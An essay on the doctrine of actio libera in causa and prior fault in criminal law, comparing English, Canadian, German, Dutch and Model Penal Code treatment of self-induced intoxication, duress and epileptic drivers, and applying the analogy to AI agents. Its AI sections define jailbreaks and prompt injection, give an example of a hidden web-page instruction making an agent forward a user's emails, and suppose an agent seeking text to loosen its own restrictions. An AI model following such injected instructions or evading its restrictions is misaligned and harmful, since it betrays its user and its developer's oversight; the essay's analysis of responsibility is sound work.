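# Prior fault, actio libera in causa and responsibility for foreseeable susceptibility in AI systems

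## The problem of people who bring on their own incapacity

*Actio libera in causa*, Latin for "an act free in its cause", is a doctrine in criminal law and moral philosophy. It allows people to be held responsible for harm they do in a state that would normally excuse them, if they are to blame for being in that state. Drunkenness is the usual example. A similar problem arises with artificial intelligence, because some systems that usually behave well will behave badly after reading certain text.

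Suppose a man drinks through an evening (T1) until he no longer knows what he is doing, and then breaks a glass over a stranger's head (T2). At T2 he does not grasp that he is hitting anyone, and people do not normally blame someone for an injury he did not know he was causing. At T1 he knew what he was doing and nobody made him do it, but he was only drinking.

Dimock (2011), in *What are Intoxicated Defenders Responsible For*, describes how this conflict appears in the common law. If an offence requires that the defendant intended or foresaw something, proof that he was too drunk to do so raises a reasonable doubt about his guilt. The intoxication defence began for that reason. But policy and the general conditions for deserving an excuse both count against letting a man escape liability through a condition he chose. Husak, however, argues in *Intoxicants and Culpability* that, with one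 small caveat, a court can judge how culpable a drunken offender is from T2 alone. He presents this as a challenge to conventional wisdom.

### Conduct, mind and timing

Lawyers divide a criminal offence into a conduct part, the *actus reus*, and a mental part, the *mens rea*. In an assault like the one in the bar, the actus reus is roughly the use of force on another person, and the mens rea is the intention to use it or recklessness about doing so. The conduct must also be voluntary, meaning that the person controlled his bodily movements. In the collection *Moral Responsibility*, Dimock (2011) gives examples of people who lack that control, including sleepwalkers, someone being attacked by a swarm of bees, and someone in a dissociative state after a blow to the head or severe emotional trauma. Lawyers call this condition automatism.

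A very drunk man may still be acting voluntarily in this sense, since he can control his movements. He more often lacks the intention or awareness that the offence requires. Whether he acts voluntarily is in doubt only when he is so drunk that he resembles the sleepwalker.

The last requirement is contemporaneity, meaning that the guilty mind must exist at the time of the guilty act. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, illustrate the problem with a burglar who has himself shot out of a cannon and through the window of a jewellery store. He is fully responsible when he arranges the shot, but he is not yet entering a building, and by the time he enters he is in mid-air and cannot control his body. Burglary requires an entry, so the act and the mental state never coincide.

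The gap is easier to close for offences such as homicide, which require only that the defendant cause a result. Getting drunk can cause a death just as pulling a trigger can. The American legal scholar Paul Robinson based a general theory of such cases on the earlier act, such as getting drunk. When an offence consists of a particular act, such as driving or breaking into a house, the earlier act is at most a cause of the forbidden one.

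### Four levels of fault

Even if T1 is the right time to examine, much depends on what the person thought then about the harm to come. Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four levels of fault.

| Fault at T1 | Attitude to the later harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants it to happen | A man means to beat his neighbour, and gets drunk first so that he can plead drunkenness afterwards |
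| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that it will happen, without aiming at it | A man has attacked somebody every time he drank spirits, and orders them again because he likes the taste |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | A man with epilepsy skips his medication, realises that he may have a seizure at the wheel, and drives |
| Negligence | The person does not think of the risk, though a reasonable person in the same position would have | A woman takes a friend's sleeping pills with wine and never looks at the leaflet, which warns of confused and aggressive behaviour |

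The fault in the table is fault towards the later harm, not towards the condition. People almost always get drunk on purpose but almost never in order to hurt someone. A court that infers from a defendant's intention to get drunk that he also intended what followed has skipped the step that most of the controversy is about. The distinction between recklessness and negligence also separates two senses of foreseeability, since the reckless person did foresee the harm and the negligent one only should have.

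The driver with epilepsy appears throughout the literature, including in *Actio Libera in Causa* (2011), a conference announcement from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. German scholars have a separate term for cases like his, *actio illicita in causa*. Finkelstein and Katz explain that it covers people who know they are likely to lapse into an irresponsible state but do not intend to. They use "know" more loosely than the table does. On the four-level scale, someone who knows only that a seizure is likely is reckless about the crash.

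### Aristotle, Pufendorf and the Latin name

The idea is much older than the term *actio libera in causa*. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports that lawgivers doubled the penalties for offences committed while drunk. He reasons that the act originated in the man himself, who could have avoided getting drunk and whose drunkenness caused his ignorance. Aristotle does not say whether the double penalty punishes two wrongs, the drinking and the offence, or one wrong that the drinking made worse.

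Aristotle then considers an offender who is simply the kind of man who does not take care. He replies that people make themselves careless by living slackly, and compares them to a man who has thrown a stone, who cannot call it back but could have chosen not to throw it. But a standing weakness counts against someone only if he helped produce it. Aristotle says that nobody reproaches a man who is blind from birth, while everyone would blame a man who was blinded by drink.

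The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694) turned these observations into a general rule about imputation, the act of treating someone as the author of an event and holding him to account for it. *The First Book on the Duty of Man and Citizen* says that nobody counts as the author of an action that was within his power "neither in itself nor in its cause". The phrase "nor in its cause" means that a drunkard can still be held responsible if it was within his power not to get drunk. Pufendorf had already applied the same distinction to ignorance and force in *Two Books of the Elements of Universal Jurisprudence*. A man who sins through drunkenness often does not and cannot know at the time what he is doing, yet he is at fault for not knowing. Likewise, a man may be unable to resist someone who forces his limbs to move, but still be to blame for getting into a position where that could happen.

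Pufendorf also had a practical reason for the rule. If losing the power to perform a duty always cancelled the duty, people would have "an easy way to evade any rather troublesome obligation", since they could destroy the power themselves. He is less consistent about what the punishment is for. In the *Elements*, the lawgiver may punish a man who has culpably lost the capacity to obey "because he can no longer obey his laws", which sounds like punishment for the loss. In the later book, others may treat him "just as if he still retained his powers", which sounds like punishment for the deed. Modern disputes about prior fault (blameworthy conduct at T1 used to ground responsibility at T2) still divide in roughly this way.

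Scholars now take their terms for Pufendorf's rule from Hruschka's *La imputación ordinaria y extraordinaria en Pufendorf* (2003), a translation of a 1984 German article. Imputation is *ordinary* when the person could have avoided the event at the decisive moment. It is *extraordinary* when he could not, but others can reproach him for being unable to. Hruschka's example is a broken window. If B smashes it unprompted, others impute the damage to him ordinarily. If A grabs B and drives B's elbow through the glass with irresistible force, ordinary imputation fails. Others may still be able to impute the damage to B extraordinarily, for instance because he joined a brawl out of high spirits or idle curiosity.

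On Hruschka's reading, an *actio libera in se* is an act free in itself, and an *actio libera in sua causa* is an act that was not free when the person did it but was free in its cause. Nobody may impute an act that was free in neither respect. Hruschka traces nearly this wording to the jurist Martini in 1770, finds it in a criminal-law text by Martini's pupil Hupka in 1779, and considers it commonplace by about 1800. He objects to the modern habits of using *actio libera in causa* for the earlier drinking, when the phrase properly refers to the later act, and of confining it to drunkenness, which was only one of Pufendorf's examples.

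Dimock (2013), in *Actio Libera in Causa*, lists Hugo Grotius and Francis Hutcheson with Pufendorf among the Enlightenment writers who shaped the doctrine's terms. Hutcheson taught moral philosophy in Glasgow and wrote a student textbook, *Philosophiae Moralis Institutio Compendiaria* (1742). Luigi Turco, who edited the 2007 edition, observes that Hutcheson kept close to the order of Pufendorf's exposition but changed its moral foundations.

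Dimock's own contribution is to separate two uses of the doctrine in present-day law. Sometimes it waives the requirement that the conduct be voluntary. At other times it stops a defendant from using a defence he would otherwise have, because he culpably created the grounds for it. She treats the first as a matter of imputation and the second as a matter of culpability, and thinks each needs its own justification. Hruschka credits the eighteenth-century philosopher Daries with a similar distinction between attributing an event to someone's will and later judging what he deserves for it. Pufendorf had dealt only with obstacles to attribution in the *Elements*, so his authority does not automatically extend to a man who acted with full control and merely arranged to have an excuse.

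### Narrow and wide versions

In the narrow version of the doctrine, a person plans his own incapacity in order to commit an offence. Joerden's *Actio libera in se and actio libera in (sua) causa* defines the doctrine more broadly, to cover anyone who acts in a state of mental incapacity for which he is responsible. The wide version drops the requirement of incapacity and covers every defendant who culpably creates the conditions of his own defence. One example, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's conference announcement, is an arsonist who, sober and in control throughout, starts a forest fire so that he can burn down a house and call it a firebreak.

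There are two independent ways to widen the doctrine. One is to lower the fault required at T1 from purpose down to negligence. The other is to extend the list of defences beyond incapacity to include self-defence and necessity. Leo Katz's *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* (2013) widens the doctrine only in the second way. The defendant must still contrive his defence, but it may be self-defence against a victim he provoked.

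Pufendorf's text contradicts some summaries of the doctrine, which present the Enlightenment version as narrow and the wide one as a modern development. In the passage on which Hruschka builds his account, a man comes under compulsion through "petulance" or idle curiosity, when with proper care he could have foreseen the danger. He was negligent but planned nothing, and his excuse is physical force, not drunkenness.

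### The two questions about AI

Most of the AI systems that raise a comparable problem are built on language models. A language model is a program that a developer trains on very large amounts of text to produce text, or commands for other software, in response to input. Its *context* is everything it has to work from at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents it has opened, and its own earlier output. Ordinary use changes the context but not the trained model, which can still behave very differently from one context to another.

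An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, over many steps to carry out a task. The result of each step enters the context for the next, so an agent partly determines what it will read. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes an input designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. For example, an agent looking for a hotel might open a page containing an invisible instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger, and follow it. Both are *corrupting inputs*, which make a system act against standards it otherwise keeps. A *susceptibility* is a standing tendency to give way to such inputs.

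Pufendorf and the criminal lawyers were writing about human beings, so their scheme can be extended to software only by analogy. Opening the page would be T1 and forwarding the emails T2. An agent that came across the page while looking for hotels resembles Pufendorf's man whose ignorance was unavoidable both in itself and in its cause. It is much closer to the man in the bar if the user had warned it about the site, or if it was searching for text that would loosen its own restrictions. Prompt injection may be closer to culpable ignorance than to drunkenness, since the agent's reasoning can be intact while it is mistaken about whose instructions it is following. It is also unclear whether an agent can be reckless or have a purpose in the sense that the four levels require.

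If the developer knew of the susceptibility, T1 becomes the release of the system, and the party at fault then is not the one that acts at T2. Strictly, this falls outside *actio libera in causa*, which concerns one person at two times. Pufendorf covered such cases with a different rule, under which owners are responsible for damage done by their animals if they failed to take due care. The attacker's guilt would not clear the developer under his scheme either, because he allows a deed to be imputed both to the person who did it and to someone who neglected a duty to prevent it.

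The developer's level of fault is harder to determine than the drinker's. Suppose a developer's tests show that one in a hundred hidden instructions succeeds, and that attackers will make a million attempts. The developer can be practically certain that about ten thousand will succeed, which looks like knowledge, but it is aware only of a risk to any particular user, which looks like recklessness.

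## How courts and legislatures treat self-induced incapacity

Criminal courts use prior fault for two purposes, which *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands* (Goldberg, Child and colleagues, 2021) calls constructing an offence and blocking a defence. A court constructs an offence when a required element, such as an intention to hit someone, is missing at T2 and the court accepts the defendant's conduct at T1 as a replacement. It blocks a defence when every element is present and the defendant has an excuse or justification, but he created the conditions for it himself.

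If a man breaks a glass over a stranger's head without knowing it, a court can convict him of assault only by constructing the offence. By contrast, a man who joins a gang and later robs a shop because the gang threatens to shoot him knows that he is robbing the shop and means to do it. He would normally have the defence of duress, and the court has to decide whether he should lose it because he joined the gang.

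Constructing an offence from prior fault is harder to justify than restricting a defence. Tim Quigley's *The Persistence of Prior Fault* accepts that the law may be entitled to restrict excuses and justifications that a defendant brought about, but finds it problematic to do the same when the "defence" is really a denial of an element of the offence. A defendant who makes that denial is claiming that the prosecution has not proved its case, rather than asking for an exception.

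### England

English law divides offences by the mental state they require. Offences of *specific intent*, such as murder, typically need an actual intention, so a defendant too drunk to form one is not guilty. Offences of *basic intent*, such as manslaughter and assault, typically need only recklessness. A court may treat someone who voluntarily took alcohol or another dangerous drug as if he had been reckless, and convict him of a basic intent offence, even if he was aware of nothing at the time.

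The division goes back to *Director of Public Prosecutions v Beard* (1920). Beard had suffocated a girl while raping her, and claimed he was too drunk to be guilty of murder. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored his murder conviction but accepted that drunkenness matters when it leaves a person unable to form a specific intent. In *R v Lipman* (1970), a man who had taken LSD killed the woman with him while believing he was fighting snakes at the centre of the earth. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Goldberg and colleagues cite the case as authority that taking a drug can make a person liable even for movements he did not voluntarily control.

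The House of Lords confirmed the scheme in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Majewski* (1977), after a man who had taken drink and drugs attacked people in a pub. The Lords thought it no wrong to hold a man answerable for injuries he causes after choosing to take a substance that makes him "cast off the restraints of reason and conscience".

A drug is dangerous in this sense if it is illegal, or if people commonly associate it with erratic or aggressive behaviour. The test is objective, so ignorance about LSD does not help a defendant. Courts treat sedatives differently. In *R v Hardie* (1985), a man whose partner had asked him to leave took some of her old Valium tablets to calm himself, after she assured him they would do no harm. He then set fire to a wardrobe in the flat. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because Valium has no reputation for making people aggressive, and the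 jury should have considered whether he was reckless in taking it. For such drugs, the prosecution must prove the defendant's own state of mind at T1, which it need not do for alcohol.

Goldberg and colleagues describe intoxication in English law as a proxy for prior fault. Courts ask whether the defendant was voluntarily intoxicated, but rarely ask what he foresaw or how the drug led to the harm. The proxy covers people who had no reason to expect violence from themselves, and misses people who deliberately go without sleep or mismanage their medication. Courts also distinguish basic from specific intent inconsistently. In *R v Heard* (2007), the Court of Appeal classed "intentional" sexual touching as basic intent.

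Innocence at T1 is not in itself a defence. Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, describes the English case of Barry Kingston, who had paedophilic tendencies on which he had never acted. A man seeking blackmail material slipped a disinhibiting drug into his drink and led him to an unconscious boy of fifteen, whom Kingston then abused. Kingston had not chosen to take the drug, but he knew what he was doing and intended to do it, so every element of the offence was present at T2. The House of Lords restored his conviction in 1994.

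English courts do not apply prior fault to insanity. In *Beard* the Lords held that if drinking brings on a disease that makes a man insane, how he acquired it is legally irrelevant. A patient who stops taking antipsychotic drugs and attacks someone in a delusion can likewise receive the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, which allows the court to send him to hospital. But the boundary between insanity and intoxication is unstable. In *R v Taj* (2018), a heavy, long-term drug user had a psychotic episode and violently attacked a man he believed was a threat. Nobody could show that any drug was still in his body, yet the court applied the intoxication rules and he received a 19-year sentence. Goldberg and colleagues object that the judges focused on whether the psychosis counted as intoxication, when they should have asked whether Taj was to blame for it.

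### Canada from *Daviault* to *Brown*

Canadian judges inherited the English scheme but used the term *general intent* for what English lawyers call basic intent. Under a rule named after *Leary v The Queen* (1978), even extreme intoxication was no defence to a general-intent crime.

Henri Daviault's case tested that rule. Tiffany recounts that he drank seven or eight bottles of beer at a bar and later took a bottle of brandy to the home of a woman who used a wheelchair. She fell asleep after half a glass, and he drank the rest of the bottle. When she woke in the night, he sexually assaulted her. He testified that he remembered nothing after his first glass, and a pharmacologist testified that a person with so much alcohol in his blood could lose contact with reality and be unaware of his actions. The trial judge allowed the defence, but the appeal court rejected it. In 1994 a majority of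 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the country's constitution, required an exception to the Leary rule. The majority reasoned that it would be unjust to convict someone whose intoxication had put him in a state akin to automatism, because he could neither act voluntarily nor have a guilty mind.

The exception was narrow. The University of Toronto's Asper Centre, which works on constitutional rights, points out that the accused had to prove he was in such a state. The public still reacted intensely. Justice Sopinka had predicted this in his dissent, where he described people who make themselves drunk and then violently injure others as "far from blameless".

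Parliament responded in 1995 by adding section 33.1 to the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), where it stayed until 2022. It removed the defence for offences involving assault or other interference with bodily integrity. The section used the language of negligence, requiring that the accused had "departed markedly" from reasonable care, but it defined a marked departure as interfering with someone's bodily integrity while in a state of self-induced intoxication that removed awareness or control. Anyone who hurt somebody while in that state therefore met the standard, however careful they had been beforehand.

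Tiffany gives an example of how far section 33.1 could reach. A man smoked marijuana to relax and fall asleep, but went into a state akin to automatism, assaulted his roommate and extensively damaged property. It took four police officers to subdue him. He had intended to become intoxicated, and under section 33.1 that intent was enough to hold him responsible.

The case that ended section 33.1 began at a party in Calgary on 12 January 2018. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Brown* (2022), a summary that court staff wrote for the public, Matthew Brown, who had no criminal record or history of mental illness, drank alcohol and ate magic mushrooms. He lost his grip on reality, broke into a nearby house and attacked the woman inside, leaving her with permanent injuries. He then broke into another house, and the couple living there called the police. The trial court declared section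 33.1 invalid and acquitted him. Alberta's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and convicted him of breaking in and committing aggravated assault. It left his acquittal for damaging property in place because section 33.1 covered only violence against people.

On 13 May 2022 the Supreme Court restored the acquittal. Justice Nicholas Kasirer wrote for a unanimous court, in a judgment in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2022). He found that the section breached two Charter rights:

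- Section 7 of the Charter protects the principles of fundamental justice. These require a voluntary act and at least a marked departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. Section 33.1 allowed a conviction without either, for example when someone had an unexpected reaction to a prescribed painkiller.
- Section 11(d) protects the presumption of innocence. Parliament may let proof of one fact stand in for another only if the first fact always leads to the second. An intention to get intoxicated does not always lead to an intention to commit violence.

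Parliament may still limit Charter rights if it can justify doing so. Kasirer accepted both of the section's aims, which were to protect victims of intoxicated violence, particularly women and children, and to hold people responsible for choosing to create the risk. He also accepted that the section might modestly deter people who knew that a drug had made them lose control before. The section failed because people could be convicted under it even if they had no reason to expect violence, and because Parliament had less harmful ways to reach the same aims. Parliament could create a separate offence of criminal intoxication, or it could allow conviction for the violent offence itself under a criminal negligence standard that required both loss of control and bodily harm to be foreseeable when the accused took the substance.

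The Supreme Court of Canada decided two similar appeals on the same day. David Sullivan had overdosed on a prescription drug, and Thomas Chan had eaten magic mushrooms. According to the Court's *Case in Brief*, Sullivan's acquittal stood, but Chan had to face a new trial because no judge had yet made a finding on whether he was in a state of automatism.

Kasirer stressed that none of these men was simply drunk. The ruling kept the ordinary rule that intoxication short of automatism is no defence to a violent crime of general intent. He also quoted an Ontario judge's doubt that alcohol alone can produce automatism. That doubt is in tension with *Daviault*, where the only intoxicant was alcohol.

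### Canada's revised section 33.1

Parliament chose the negligence standard, and the new law received royal assent 41 days after the judgment. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights began studying the bill only that September, when it was already in force.

The revised section of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022) applies to someone whose self-induced intoxication left him unaware of his behaviour or unable to control it consciously. He still commits the violent offence if, before he was in that state, he departed markedly from the care that a reasonable person would take in consuming intoxicants. The inquiry into fault has therefore moved from T2 to T1. To decide whether there was a marked departure, the court must consider whether it was objectively foreseeable that the substance could cause extreme intoxication and lead him to harm someone. It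 must also consider all other relevant circumstances, including anything he did to avoid the risk, such as giving his car keys to a sober friend and asking her to stay with him.

Tiffany's paraphrase of the test puts "and/or" between the risk of extreme intoxication and the risk of harm. The statute uses "and", which is more demanding, since many substances can foreseeably make a person lose awareness without making him dangerous. The court must weigh foreseeability in judging how far the accused fell short, but the prosecution does not have to prove it as a separate element.

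A person who fails the test is guilty of the full violent offence. The official summary in the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (self-induced extreme intoxication)* (2022) refers to "negligent" intoxication, but the person is convicted of assault, sexual assault or manslaughter, as a sober offender would be. Tiffany thinks the new test is probably constitutional but rejects it on philosophical grounds, because it joins a guilty mind at T1 to an act at T2.

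### The Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code is a criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under section 2.08, intoxication can defeat a charge that requires purpose or knowledge. But if a charge requires recklessness, a person's unawareness of a risk is immaterial if it was due to self-induced intoxication and he would have been aware of the risk when sober.

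Under this test, the court treats the man as reckless if he would have noticed the danger at T2 had he been sober, regardless of what he foresaw while drinking. The House of Lords took a similar approach 15 years later in *Majewski*.

They did allow for unknown susceptibility. The code provides a defence for *pathological intoxication*, a reaction grossly excessive for the amount taken in someone who does not know he is susceptible. The defence applies only if the reaction deprives him of substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct is wrong or to obey the law.

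### Germany

German judges ask, in order, whether the defendant's conduct and state of mind fit the definition of the offence, whether the conduct was wrongful, and whether he was to blame for it. Intoxication usually matters at the third question. A very drunk man can intend to hit someone and still be excused under section 20 of the German Criminal Code if he could not appreciate that it was wrong or could not act on that knowledge. Courts generally consider a complete excuse when his blood alcohol was above 0.3 per cent and a reduced sentence when it was above 0.2 per cent, but they also look at his tolerance for alcohol and how he behaved. German courts therefore mostly use prior fault to block an excuse, whereas English courts use it to construct an offence.

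The excuse fails if *actio libera in causa* applies. In the textbook case, the defendant drinks to work up the courage for a crime he has already planned. The doctrine also applies if he foresaw the offence while drinking and accepted the risk. Goldberg and colleagues describe a man who got drunk in order to have sex with someone and then had sex with a minor. The court applied the doctrine although he had not planned that offence. A negligent form covers offences that the defendant should have foreseen.

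Unlike the English courts, Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, requires more to establish foresight when a defendant took illegal drugs than when they drank alcohol. It reasons that people generally know better what alcohol may do to them.

No German statute contains the doctrine, and the constitution forbids criminal liability without a basis in written law. Section 20 excuses a person who lacks capacity "at the time of the commission of the offence". Most German scholars defend the doctrine by arguing that the offence begins when the defendant starts to get drunk, while he is still sober enough to be blamed.

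The Federal Court of Justice accepts that answer in general, but on 22 August 1996 it refused to apply it to drunk driving and dangerous driving. Getting drunk is not the start of driving a car, just as the burglar in the cannon had not begun to enter the jewellery store when he arranged the shot. The ruling covered only traffic offences, but critics have applied its reasoning more widely, since drinking before an assault also looks like preparation for it.

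When *actio libera in causa* does not apply, prosecutors can charge the defendant under section 323a, the offence of dangerous intoxication. A person commits it if he intentionally or negligently becomes intoxicated, commits a wrongful act in that state, and cannot be punished for that act because he lacked capacity or because the court cannot rule that out. He need not have foreseen any harm. The maximum sentence is five years, or the maximum for the wrongful act if that is lower.

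In theory the defendant is guilty only of putting himself in a dangerous state, but his sentence depends partly on what he did next, which had no connection with his fault. Some German scholars think this conflicts with the principle that punishment should match guilt. Others think five years is too short when someone has died. Goldberg and colleagues note that prosecutors seem reluctant to use the offence.

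### The Netherlands

Dutch courts rarely need prior fault to construct an offence, because they treat intent as more a legal concept than a psychological one. A mental disturbance negates intent only if the defendant had completely lost insight into what he was doing, and intoxication alone does not meet that standard. Courts instead use prior fault, which Dutch lawyers call *culpa in causa*, to block a defence, most often the plea that a drug-induced psychosis made the defendant unaccountable.

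Two Dutch Supreme Court decisions show how the doctrine widened. In the 1981 case, the defendant had killed his grandmother in a psychosis after taking cocaine and heroin together. He had experienced the bad effects before and was already agitated, but he injected a higher dose, and the court held him responsible for his condition. In the 2008 case, the defendant had become psychotic after using cannabis, which had never happened to him before. His lawyers argued that such a reaction was unlikely, but the court rejected the plea because he could have known that cannabis is not entirely free of risk.

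By 2008, a general awareness that drugs can be harmful was enough to establish fault. Dutch courts are more careful with prescribed medicine. They ask whether the patient knew or should have known about the side effects, and usually hold him at fault only if he took the wrong dose or drank alcohol with it.

### One assault in five legal systems

In 1997 Noa Nadruku, a professional rugby league player, got extremely drunk and severely assaulted two women in a bar in Canberra. The Australian magistrates' court acquitted him after finding that he had been too drunk to form the necessary intent. Goldberg and colleagues work out how the courts in England, Germany and the Netherlands would have dealt with him. The Canadian result in the table comes from applying the revised section 33.1 to the same facts.

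| Place | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 1997 | Whether he formed the intent | Acquittal |
| England | Whether he chose to drink | Guilty of assault occasioning actual bodily harm |
| Canada | Whether he can prove a state akin to automatism and, if so, whether his drinking was a marked departure from reasonable care | Guilty of assault, unless he proves automatism and his drinking was not a marked departure |
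| Germany | Whether he had capacity and, if not, whether he planned or should have foreseen an assault | Guilty of dangerous intoxication |
| Netherlands | Whether he had completely lost insight into his behaviour | Guilty of intentional assault |

The German result depends on the assumption that Nadruku had no reason to expect that he would become violent. If he had attacked someone the last few times he got drunk, *actio libera in causa* would probably apply, and he would be guilty of assault. The same history would count against him in Canada because it would make the harm more foreseeable. In England he would be convicted of the assault with or without that history.

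For an assault like this, the label of the German offence matters more than its penalty, because Goldberg and colleagues put the maximum for serious bodily assault at five years, the same as for dangerous intoxication. If one of the women had died, that five-year limit would have been far more favourable to him than an English manslaughter conviction, which can carry a life sentence.

### Drivers and other people with a known susceptibility

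An AI agent that usually behaves well but can be led to misbehave by particular inputs is more like a driver with epilepsy or diabetes than a drunk person, because the driver has a lasting condition that is harmless most of the time.

In *People v Decina* (1956), a driver who knew that he was subject to seizures had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children in Buffalo, New York. New York's highest court held that the prosecution could charge him with criminal negligence, even though he was unconscious when the car struck them, because he had chosen to drive alone on a public road knowing that he might lose control without warning. The court still upheld an order for a new trial, because the first jury had heard confidential evidence from a doctor.

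The statute covered driving, and Decina was driving, fully conscious and aware of the danger, before the seizure began, so the judges did not need to replace a missing element. His case differs from that of the German drunk drivers of 1996, who had finished drinking before they started to drive.

In a German case from 1994, much depended on what the driver knew. A man with epilepsy had caused a fatal accident during a seizure, and the trial court convicted him of negligent killing without using *actio libera in causa*. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the conviction because the trial judges had not properly considered whether he personally could have foreseen the accident. He had little understanding of his illness, his doctor had never warned him, and he had driven for years without trouble. Similarly, under English law, a diabetic who takes insulin, fails to eat properly and then drives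 can be guilty if he foresaw that he might lose control in dangerous circumstances.

German courts may not punish a person for his character or way of life (*Lebensführungsschuld*), a limit that matters for any agent with a lasting weakness. So addiction is not prior fault in itself, and a patient's refusal of treatment cannot count against him if it is a symptom of his illness. The court has to identify something specific the person did. For example, an alcoholic may be to blame for entering a situation that could turn violent if he knew, or should have known, that drink would make him lose control.

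By analogy, a developer would resemble Decina if it knew its model had a susceptibility and deployed it where that susceptibility could foreseeably hurt someone. The susceptibility alone would not put the developer at fault. A warning from an outside tester would matter for the same reason a warning from the doctor would have mattered in the German case.

### People who expose themselves to threats

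An AI agent that follows a hidden instruction is also a little like a person acting under duress, whose mind is working normally but who is carrying out someone else's wishes. Courts have had to decide whether he can still plead duress when he put himself within reach of the people who threatened him.

The leading English case is *R v Hasan* (2005). The defendant worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency, and claimed that her violent boyfriend had forced him to commit a burglary. The House of Lords held that duress is unavailable to someone who voluntarily associates with criminals when he foresees, or should foresee, a risk that they will use threats of violence to compel him, even if he does not foresee what they will make him do.

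Section 2.09(2) of the Model Penal Code is more lenient than *Hasan*. A person loses the defence entirely only if he recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable. If he was negligent, he loses it only for offences that require no more than negligence. Under *Hasan*, a careless choice of company could deprive someone of the defence even for a crime that requires intention.

German law denies the excuse of duress to a person who caused the danger himself, if the court could expect him to put up with it. Judges can still reduce his sentence considerably because he was under extreme pressure. Dutch courts may deny the excuse to someone who consciously put himself in a dangerous situation. They also take his occupation into account, because some professions carry a higher standard of care.

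Courts are more lenient with people who provoke a fight and then have to defend themselves. English courts deny self-defence to someone who deliberately created the need for it. In Germany, a person who provoked an attack on purpose usually loses the defence, while one who only foresaw the attack keeps a limited version. Some German scholars would instead leave the right of self-defence intact and punish the earlier provocation. Goldberg and colleagues call this view *actio illicita in causa*, a narrower use of the term than Finkelstein and Katz's. German courts reject this view because it would make the same act both lawful and unlawful.

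Duress is only a partial guide to prompt injection, because a person under duress knows whose orders he is following, while the agent has mistaken a stranger's instruction for its user's. As in duress cases, though, it matters whether someone sent the agent to a place where hostile instructions were likely or it went there by itself.

### What legal practice can establish

Courts and legislatures in all these countries found they had to consider how the defendant came to be incapacitated. They generally distinguish a chosen drink from a spiked one, and a drug with a bad reputation from a medicine taken as prescribed. They disagree about whether the defendant must also have been able to foresee harm to others. England does not require this for well-known intoxicants, and Dutch courts no longer require anything specific to have been foreseeable. Canada made foreseeability of harm central in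 2022. In Germany, it determines whether the defendant is convicted of the violent offence or of dangerous intoxication. Goldberg and colleagues favour the German approach and would require foresight of at least the type of crime.

These rules are not necessarily just, and the people who made them often gave practical reasons for them. In *Majewski* the Lords conceded that the law had logical problems but defended it as "founded on common sense and experience rather than strict logic". Dutch lawyers tend to defend their doctrine as pragmatic. Canada's first section 33.1 followed a public outcry and was in force for 27 years before a unanimous court found that morally innocent people could be convicted under it.

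## Arguments over whether earlier fault can replace later fault

The Lords deciding *Majewski* could appeal to common sense. Philosophers and legal theorists have looked for a principle that explains why a man's fault at T1, when he was only drinking, should affect what he deserves for an assault at T2. Nearly all of them want to hold him responsible for something, but they disagree about whether it is the assault or the drinking, and about how bad it was.

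### Keeping the defence and punishing its contrivance

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, proposed that courts stop taking defences away from people who brought about the conditions for them. A defendant would keep his excuse or justification for the later act. The court would separately consider the earlier conduct that gave rise to the defence, and convict him for that conduct if he already had the fault that the later offence requires.

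Robinson was reacting to American statutes that he found inconsistent and often irrational. Several states denied the necessity defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency in any way, however innocently. Under such a statute, a camper whose defective muffler started a forest fire could be guilty of arson for burning a strip of land to limit the damage. Some self-defence statutes, read literally, denied a man the right to defend himself if his choice of house paint provoked his neighbour into attacking him. Robinson also found that the Model Penal Code took a different approach to each of the five defences he examined. Its necessity provision can deny the defence to people who cause an emergency recklessly or negligently but doesn't mention people who cause one on purpose, so an arsonist could apparently still use it.

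Robinson's main example is a version of the firebreak case in which a man starts a forest fire as a pretext for burning his enemy's farm. Once the fire is heading for a town, somebody ought to burn the farm to create a firebreak, no matter who. If the law denied the man a justification, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farmer would be entitled to stop him. The man would also be committing a crime, while a neighbour who helped him burn the farm would be acting lawfully.

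The argument is simpler for excuses. A person cannot control his limbs during a seizure, whether or not he skipped his medication, so a court that punishes him for the movements punishes him for something he could not help at the time.

Robinson would convict the man of intentionally destroying the farm, on the ground that he started the forest fire in order to bring that about. His draft statute has three parts:

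- A person who causes the conditions of his own justification or excuse does not lose it for that reason.
- He is guilty of an offence if he causes those conditions with the fault that the offence requires, and he or somebody else then does what the offence prohibits.
- He can plead any defence that he had at T1, for example that someone forced him to start the fire.

Under the middle provision, the burglar in the cannon would be guilty of burglary because he caused his own entry into the store and had the necessary intention when he arranged the shot.

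The idea has a precedent in the law on innocent agents. If a husband gets a hypnotist to make a stranger kill his wife, the husband is guilty of the killing. Robinson sees no reason for a different result if the hypnotist makes the husband do it himself. He also compares such cases with ordinary recklessness. A mechanic knows that her accelerator has been sticking but takes the car out on an open highway. The accelerator jams, and she kills four children crossing the road. She could not have stopped by then, but she had taken the risk when she set out.

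Whether earlier fault can replace later fault depends largely on what the fault at T1 was about. Someone who knowingly enters a dangerous situation to help a relative held hostage does not intend the robbery that the captors then force him to commit. Robinson would therefore reject the rule in *Hasan*, under which a person can lose the defence of duress even if he did not foresee what crime he would be forced to commit.

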